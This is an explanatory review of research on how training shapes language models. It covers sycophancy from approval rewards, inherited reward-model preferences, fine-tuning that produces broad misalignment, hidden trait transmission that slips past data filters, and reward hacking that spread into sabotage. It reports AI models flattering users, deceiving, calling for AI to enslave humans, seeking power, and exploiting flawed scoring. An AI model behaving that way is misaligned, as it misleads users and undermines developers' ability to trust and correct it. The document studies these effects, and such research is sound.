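Inaccuracy itself probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no added effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A reward for persuasion can therefore lower accuracy without specifically rewarding falsehoods, because it rewards making more claims and doesn't penalise mistakes. These results also suggest that a model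 could become more accurate without becoming much less persuasive, although the experiment didn't test a reward for both.

### Training to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated markets in which models compete for customers, voters and social media users. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. Both had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages about the same subject.

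The researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that won. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the percentage of these messages that contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
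|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. The trained models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

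The largest increase El and Zou describe is 188.6%, from 1.7 to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. The other changes are small in absolute terms. After training on winning messages, Qwen's sales pitches went from about 9 misrepresentations in 1,024 to about 15. The trained model won only 50.1% of contests against the original, so competitive success can't explain that increase. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

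The results suggest that winning an audience often, but not always, conflicts with accuracy. A comparison with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change comes from selecting winning messages. The audience was also simulated, although the preference carried over to people in one case, where human participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

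### Why developers still use approval

People can often tell whether an answer is useful, because they know whether it addressed their question, whether they understood it, and whether it was far too long. Checks for factual accuracy miss most of this. A model trained only on such checks can become less helpful, as happened in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments on checking answers against web pages.

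Approval training also helped make base models usable as assistants. Sharma and colleagues partly blame human ratings for sycophancy, but they also note that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves the quality of answers as people judge it. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI defended the thumbs-down button, saying that a click on it usually means something went wrong. Approval is most useful and reliable when raters have the knowledge and time to notice an answer's faults.

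### Do better raters help?

Giving raters more time may not be enough. For the passage questions, one of the reward models Wen and colleagues used was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. Training a language model with it still raised the evaluators' error rate, and by more than training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes did. The evaluators had three minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with unlimited time would also have been misled.

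Choosing raters differently, or giving them different instructions, looks more promising. Chatbot Arena users voted for whichever answer they liked. Community Alignment's ratings, which came from annotators recruited across countries to study differences in values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data don't reward agreement where a correction is needed. But the two datasets also contain different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference, and nobody has shown that a model trained on the better ratings would be less sycophantic.

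### AI judges with a written standard

A developer can instead give an AI judge written criteria. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Before each conversation, they added a short dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers. When they used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from many candidates, the selected answers were more truthful with this dialogue than without it. The reward model could evidently detect some falsehoods that it would otherwise have rewarded.

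Grading criteria that sound harmless can reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

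They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with these rubrics, and others with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was only 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing when training ended. In all 20 pairs, the model trained for the value wrongly agreed more often than the one trained for its opposite, which is good evidence that the wording of a rubric matters. But the effect was small, and rubrics for randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. Models trained with rubrics that discouraged agreement were still far from accurate.

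### Adding a reward for accuracy

The hypothetical example shows why a separate accuracy reward could help. The convincing wrong answer has an approval rate of 0.9, against 0.7 for the correct one. A bonus of 0.3 for correctness would raise the correct answer's reward to 1.0, and at a β of 20 the model would be right 98.7% of the time instead of 15.5%. A bonus below 0.2 would leave the convincing wrong answer with the highest reward, so strong enough training would still favour it. This threshold could be why several modest changes were enough to make GPT-4o sycophantic, if OpenAI's explanation is right.

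Any reward for verified correctness requires someone or something that can tell which answer is correct. That is difficult for a question such as whether a user was right to stop speaking to a relative. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, but they haven't tested either.

Misleading answers are also difficult to detect after training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of the model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary approval training.

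### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. The newest were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released stronger models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near the low end. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce high rates, although the comparison can't show which methods produced the low ones. Because the messages were designed to be difficult, the rates don't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

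Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the person in the message made every model more sycophantic, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A model that does well on isolated questions may therefore agree more readily when used in an assistant that remembers its users.

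The user's attitude made an even larger difference. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed 34% of the time when the user signalled in the message that they didn't want disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it.

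## Can reward undo what the training text taught?

According to the reward formula, a large enough reward can override almost anything a model learned from text. In practice, developers apply a limited amount of reward, and the reward model that scores the answers can favor certain answers because of its own pretraining.

### What reward models inherit

Christian and colleagues study reward models by giving the model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having it score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This finds the highest- and lowest-rated answers without sampling. In earlier work, they compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

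The researchers tested whether this pattern was general, using ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the best. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, as in "success") or communion (relationships, as in "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when the question asked about the best thing. These differences reversed when it asked about the worst thing.

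On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same split appears in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models give these words, even before post-training. Christian and colleagues also turned the reward formula around to ask what reward would change a Gemma model into a Llama model. Up to a constant for each question, it is proportional to

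log(probability in Llama ÷ probability in Gemma)

This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For two small models, "Freedom" then had the highest implied reward among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

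### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. It took about 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

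That figure doesn't apply to every reward model. One built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either of the others. Two reward models from other researchers, also based on Llama and Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and this may also preserve its preferences, but no experiment has tested that effect on its own.

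### Why the starting text can count twice

Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant through both the model being trained and the reward model that scores its answers. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and β is 2. A reward model that scores the two words equally leaves the odds at 2 to 1. If it scores "freedom" 0.5 higher, perhaps because it started from the same base model, the odds rise to 2 × exp(2 × 0.5), or about 5.4 to 1. If it scores "love" 0.5 higher instead, the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1.

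A developer could use a reward model from another family to counteract an inherited preference, but that model would add preferences from its own training text, as talkie's modern judge brought back modern formatting. Reducing the base model's influence during reward training would also be only a partial fix, because the scores would still reflect the reward model's preferences.

Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with these reward models, so it is unknown how large the effect would be on a finished assistant. Their results also come from one-word answers, and assistants usually say much more than that, although their earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

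### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

Later training may reverse changes that reward or fine-tuning made to a model's behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity: a model returns close to its earlier behaviour after further training on much less data than the original change required.

They measure how well a model predicts a text by its compression rate, the length of the encoded text divided by its original length. They derive that when a little new text disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

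loss of fit × size of dataset ≈ constant

If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data should worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the corpus. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less. But the derivation treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular distribution of answers within each dataset, and they call this assumption its main theoretical limitation.

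In one test, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others' answers. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers were the safest at first, but they lost that safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, which fits the idea that the models were approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop in safety was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

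Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the reversal differently. In the simplest version of their theory, a model's current answers create a force that pushes its behaviour back:

force = −(share of good answers × their narrowness) + (share of bad answers × their narrowness)

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, calculated separately for answers that turn out good and answers that turn out bad. It is 1 if all the answers in a group start with the same token, and 0.1 if they start with any of ten equally likely tokens. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and all start with the same token, while the unsafe ones start with any of ten equally likely tokens. The force is −(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.1), or −0.89. If the safe answers also start with any of ten equally likely tokens, the force is only −0.08. The examples in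 the new training data add another force.

This expression does not refer directly to the pretraining text. It predicts that safety training on formulaic answers is easier to undo, and Huang and colleagues found this in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on safe answers from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Models trained to give harmful answers also became harmless again after a few training steps on benign data.

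In their most telling experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model towards one behaviour, trained it back until its score matched the starting point, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. A model that had returned to its pretraining state would relearn at the same speed however long the first training lasted, so elasticity can't be the whole explanation. But they couldn't measure the forces directly, and their theory covers fine-tuning on limited data, not reward training.

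The effect of later training also depends on its content. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples and argues that reversion is triggered most by those that differ most from the aligned model's own answers. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model that had learned compassion towards animals in midtraining scored 60.2% on it before fine-tuning on general helpfulness and 35.7% afterwards. After fine-tuning on code instead, it scored 65.2%, which wasn't significantly different from the original. Further training evidently doesn't erase every value learned late, and the effects of training on documents also largely persisted in experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues.

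### Following values through post-training

Researchers can also save copies of a model throughout post-training and measure when its values change. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for the conflict between honesty and kindness. In their scenarios, someone privately rates another person's cake or poem from 1 to 5 stars and then has to comment on it. The model chooses one of eight short comments, such as calling a bad cake "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

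Researchers followed a Qwen and a Llama model through eight training runs, covering every combination of two preference datasets and two algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. As expected, the models gave information more weight when the dataset emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than when it emphasised harmlessness. But Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did whichever dataset it learned from.

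Under reinforcement learning, all the models did converge on one measure, the balance they favoured between seeming informative and seeming kind. Murthy and colleagues started from models that had already gone through their developers' post-training, so the lasting differences aren't necessarily due to pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The fine-tuned models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model (0.104) than by fine-tuning data (0.028), on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. Both groupings were weak, but grouping by pretrained model was also the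 clearer of the two in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

Fine-tuning still had a large effect. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of an argument, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Most models' scores still moved in the same direction when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data. Neither base model had much of this bias, so pretraining seems to have influenced how the models responded to fine-tuning more than how they behaved before it. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the training text may not be the only cause of the difference.

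### The case that post-training matters more

Opinions on public issues appear easier to change than these subtler tendencies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers.

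WildChat and Alpaca are both meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions. Yet training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in the smallest Llama model, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

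Training on two standard preference datasets usually changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length but expressed similar values, so such data provide little signal for changing the model's opinions.

They therefore wrote 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. The table shows the smallest Llama model's support for immigration when the supportive answer was always preferred.

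| Training method | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty (PPO) | 0 |
| Direct training on pairs, relative to the starting model (DPO) | +53 |
| Direct training on pairs until a fixed margin separates them (SimPO) | +15 |

Reward can change a model's opinions if the preference data clearly favour one side and the method allows a large enough change. For example, weakening the KL penalty let reinforcement learning move the model further. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that position, because opposition had started with a low probability.

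The best evidence from deployed assistants is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's usual examples, without any reinforcement learning. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released versions on ethical dilemmas, refusals, a programming task that offered a chance to cheat, and 50,000 real user prompts.

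This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning contributes little to these particular behaviours in Gemini, though Google DeepMind warns that the finding may not apply to other models. It doesn't show that fine-tuning matters more than pretraining, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining. Reward may also have influenced the behaviours indirectly, if models already trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the fine-tuning examples.

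It is also hard to control a model's traits by choosing its fine-tuning examples. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait.

Reward had a larger effect on Olmo 3, at least temporarily. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracks how often the model's answers to 76 tasks showed signs of seeking power or resources as a means to some other goal. The rate was 25% after fine-tuning, 38% after training on preference pairs and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but it fell below 25% by the end of training. Comparing only the fine-tuned and final models, as the Gemini experiment did, would have missed most of this change. Reward may also have noticeably changed OpenAI's GPT-4o in the update that made it sycophantic.

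### Why the studies disagree

Model size probably explains little of the disagreement. The gap between "freedom" and "love" and the rebound that Ji and colleagues measured both grew with size, so neither result is a reason to expect inherited tendencies to fade in larger models. The Gemini models are much more capable than most of the others, but the experiment on them compared stages of training, not models with different pretraining.

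The amount and strength of post-training matter more. Christian and colleagues could offset one inherited difference with about 100,000 preference pairs but not with 77,000. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that a model's default position in free-form answers shifted further as reward pressure increased. Under weak pressure, models rewarded for going against the base model's default still leaned toward that default. Commercial developers may use far more preference data than these experiments, but a strong KL penalty or preference pairs with similar values could still leave inherited preferences in place.

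The studies also measure different things. Scoring single words can reveal a slight preference that never appears in a full answer. A model that learned from WildChat to answer neutrally about immigration could still prefer "freedom" to "love", because its training examples taught it how to discuss a controversial topic, not which word to choose. A model's conduct can also differ from its stated values, as Baines and colleagues found with their charter for assigning crews.

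Even among survey questions, the measured effect of post-training depends on the subject. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares questions on subjects that post-training covered with questions on subjects it didn't, for values associated with political party, education and religion. In Qwen3-8B, the average strength of the resulting preferences was 30 to 35 points on covered subjects and 9 to 20 on the others. A developer who tests only covered subjects will therefore overestimate how far post-training has changed a model's values.

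## Why does narrow training change behaviour outside its subject?

Post-training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects its training examples never mention, because any set of examples fits many rules. If every example shows an assistant writing unsafe code, the model could learn to write unsafe code, to be careless about everything, or to harm the people it talks to. The developer chooses the examples but doesn't directly control which rule the model learns.

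### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning to the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests, each answered only with flawed code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to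 zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Three controls help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code wasn't enough. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The effect is therefore more than a loss of safety training. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, and the effect disappeared. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

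Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model with instructions to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers too, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples.

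Format also mattered for the insecure-code models. Some seemed unaffected until the researchers asked for answers written as Python strings, so a developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could miss the problem.

Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a solution. Betley and colleagues tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 training steps. The models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. By then they already differed in the code they wrote, but the insecure-code models were still getting better at their task. They had not fully learned the narrow task before their broader behaviour changed.

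### Which character is the model playing?

The leading explanation is that narrow training changes which persona a model adopts from among the characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. Someone who quietly gives a trusting user dangerous code is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, who would also give bad advice about other things. A teacher who writes flawed code for a security class is not malicious, which would explain why the stated purpose made such a difference.

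There is also evidence from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into patterns called features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other and could predict whether a model would show it. OpenAI, where the work was done, adds that misaligned reasoning models occasionally write in their reasoning that they have a "bad boy persona". A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but these descriptions agree with the internal measurements.

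Researchers at MATS, a research and mentoring programme in AI safety, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. None of the training examples needed to be harmful, because the model could fill in the rest of the character from what it had learned in pretraining.

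The persona account doesn't by itself explain why a model adopts the broad rule when a narrow one would also fit. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only within the trained subject if developers add a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model learns general misalignment, which predicts the training examples better. General misalignment is also more robust to small disturbances to the network and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

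In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to get a model to learn only the narrow rule. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Misalignment also varied across questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The bad examples start the change, but the model's earlier training helps determine which questions it affects.

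The effect doesn't require safety training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers even more often than the post-trained version. The comparison is rough, because the base model answered everything with code and the researchers had to place their questions inside a web application. An answer that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

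### Tasks, subjects and earlier exposure

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that training a model on bad answers affected its behaviour unevenly across tasks. If the model had simply become a malicious character, one would expect it to be malicious in all of them. The researchers wrote good and bad answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They then fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers for one combination of subject and task at a time, and tested them on all twelve combinations.

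Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others, but the training affected its criticism less. Training on advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Part of the pattern arises because some tasks leave less room for harm. For example, a summary of a mathematics passage can't be very harmful and still make sense. But that alone doesn't explain why misalignment usually spread most when the model was tested on the task it was trained on.

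Askin and colleagues then trained a small model from scratch on meaningless artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last step of a sequence. They called one kind of answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was better. After training the model to give the aligned answers everywhere, they fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject, and measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers in other subjects.

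The change spread even though these data contained no characters or harm. It spread most through tasks the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model performs a well-learned task in much the same way in every subject, so changing how it does the task in one subject changes how it does it in others. These results show that the effects of narrow training can spread without a character, though they don't refute the persona account for real language.

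The artificial data also let the researchers vary how many misaligned answers the model saw in pretraining. The table shows how much the rate of misaligned answers rose in subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Pretraining with 32.5% misaligned answers | Pretraining with 100% misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |
| Easiest | 15–18% | 15–18% |

Earlier exposure roughly doubled the spread on the hardest task and had little effect on the easiest. On the hardest task, the spread also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the trained subject, so more effective fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase. This is some evidence that bad examples in pretraining can make a model more vulnerable later, even after alignment training has hidden their effect. But the model was very small, and the most extreme corpus contained no aligned answers, which would not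 be true of any real corpus.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all these experiments, a careful reader of the training data could have noticed something wrong with the examples or guessed whose character they described. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can also pass through data that don't refer to it. They call this subliminal learning.

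Researchers told a "teacher", a copy of the small model GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. A program removed any answer that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and they kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no comparable effect.

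Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students whose teachers were not misaligned. It also made slightly more false statements on a test of common misconceptions.

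The researchers got a similar result with written solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded wrong answers and anything that another model judged even mildly suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, some of them recommending murder.

Two results suggest that the filters did not miss a subtle reference to owls. A model that read the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, showed no new preference. The trait also failed to pass reliably between models with different starting parameters. If the numbers contained a readable message about owls, a different model should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began from the same parameters.

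Cloud and colleagues prove that a shared starting point is enough to produce the effect in any neural network, at least for one small training step. A simplified version of the argument considers a single output, such as the score of one number. Let d be the change in the teacher's parameters when it learns to prefer owls, and let g be the direction in which changing the parameters raises the output fastest. The teacher's output then changes by about g · d, where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A student that learns to copy this output changes its own parameters by k × (g · d) × g, where k is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

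student's change · d = k × (g · d)²

Because a square can't be negative, copying the teacher's numbers never moves the student against the teacher's change, and nearly always moves it at least slightly in the same direction. The student therefore gets a little closer to preferring owls. The argument would fail if the student started from different parameters, because the gap between the two models' outputs would then mostly reflect their different starting points.

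### Can developers find the problem by inspecting the data?

Filters like those O'Brien and colleagues used to remove hazardous biology check what a document is about, so they can't catch a trait that the document doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety checks should also cover where training data came from and which models wrote it. Developers increasingly need such records because models now write part of the pretraining text too, as they did for K2-Horizon. Subliminal learning may also partly explain why removing examples of an unwanted trait did so little in Google DeepMind's experiments, although nobody has shown this.

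The need for a shared starting point limits the danger. Text from a competitor's model should pass on few hidden traits, while the riskiest source is an earlier version of the developer's own model. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for some animals passed between copies of a model and others didn't, for unknown reasons. They also used much simpler prompts than developers do.

A teacher model can pass on misalignment even if it writes none of the training text. Askin and colleagues compared three ways of training a student model on a misaligned teacher. In the first, the student learned to predict answers the teacher had written. In the second, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. In the third, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The table shows misalignment rates for Llama 3.1 8B, which started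 at 6.7%. The teachers averaged 83.3%.

| What the student learned from | Varied harmless requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| The teacher's scores for the student's answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The researchers filtered the teacher's answers to the harmless requests to remove signs of misalignment. In a separate test on a Qwen model, they also filtered the student's own answers before each training update, which made no difference. Even the original dataset's correct solutions to mathematics problems raised Llama's rate to 21.8% when the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for them.

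The second and third methods are easier to explain than the owl experiment. A misaligned teacher gives harmful continuations a higher probability even when it is processing a harmless answer, and a student trained to copy all its probabilities learns this directly. But the practical conclusion is similar, because the training signal can still be harmful when the text is harmless. The student learned less misalignment from mathematics data, so the data affected how much it learned, but the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. When a model misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities for answers written by a model misaligned on summarising sports, the student's pattern of bad behaviour followed that of the medical tutoring model.

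### When reward teaches cheating

Reward can spread bad behaviour much as training examples can. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that learned to exploit flawed scoring in programming tasks, earning reward for code that passed the checks without doing the job. The model also became worse in ways unrelated to programming, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

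When the researchers' instructions said that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating was much less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. This parallels the security class example, with reward as the source of the training signal. Cheating suggests an untrustworthy assistant when it goes against the developer's wishes, but an obedient one when the developer has allowed it. A developer who can't find every flaw in a scoring program may therefore be able to limit the damage by telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable.

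Removing the cheating from the data afterwards may not prevent misalignment. Askin and colleagues cite work on models that cheat in realistic training, in which filtering out the episodes of cheating didn't remove the later misalignment. One would expect this if the remaining text still carried the trait. The same concern applies to milder faults such as sycophancy, although the experiments on hidden traits didn't test this.

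Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, can become misaligned too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reward models on one narrow kind of harmful data made them prefer worse answers to better ones in unrelated subjects. Harmless fine-tuning didn't have this effect. The reward models were more vulnerable than the language models they were built from, and their general ability, measured on a standard benchmark for reward models, didn't fall substantially. Developers often reuse openly released reward models, so one with reversed preferences could affect many assistants before anyone noticed.

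### Good behaviour can spread too

The damage from narrow training is surprisingly easy to undo. Wang et al. restored a misaligned model by training it on only a few hundred harmless examples. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any one of their twelve combinations of subject and task reduced misalignment to near zero, even when both differed from the original bad training.

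Harmless examples can also prevent the problem if they are in the training data from the start. According to Betley and colleagues, at least 75% of the examples in one experiment had to be insecure code before the model became broadly misaligned. In the trading-ship experiment, 2% was enough because the other examples fitted both motives, whereas an honest answer to a programming request is evidence against a malicious character.

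Developers depend on this kind of spread because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. If they know that only part of a change will carry over, it can make sense to overshoot the target in training. Suppose a developer wants a model to become 10 points more cautious both in chats and when using tools, but can train it only on chats, and half of any change carries over to tool use. Suppose also that the penalty for missing each target is the square of the miss. Raising caution in chats by 10 points leaves tool use 5 points short, for a total penalty of 25. Raising it by 12 points overshoots by 2 in chats and leaves tool use 4 points short, for a total penalty of 4 + 16, or 20, the lowest possible. If the whole change carried over, a 10-point increase in chats would meet both targets, and there would be no reason to overshoot.

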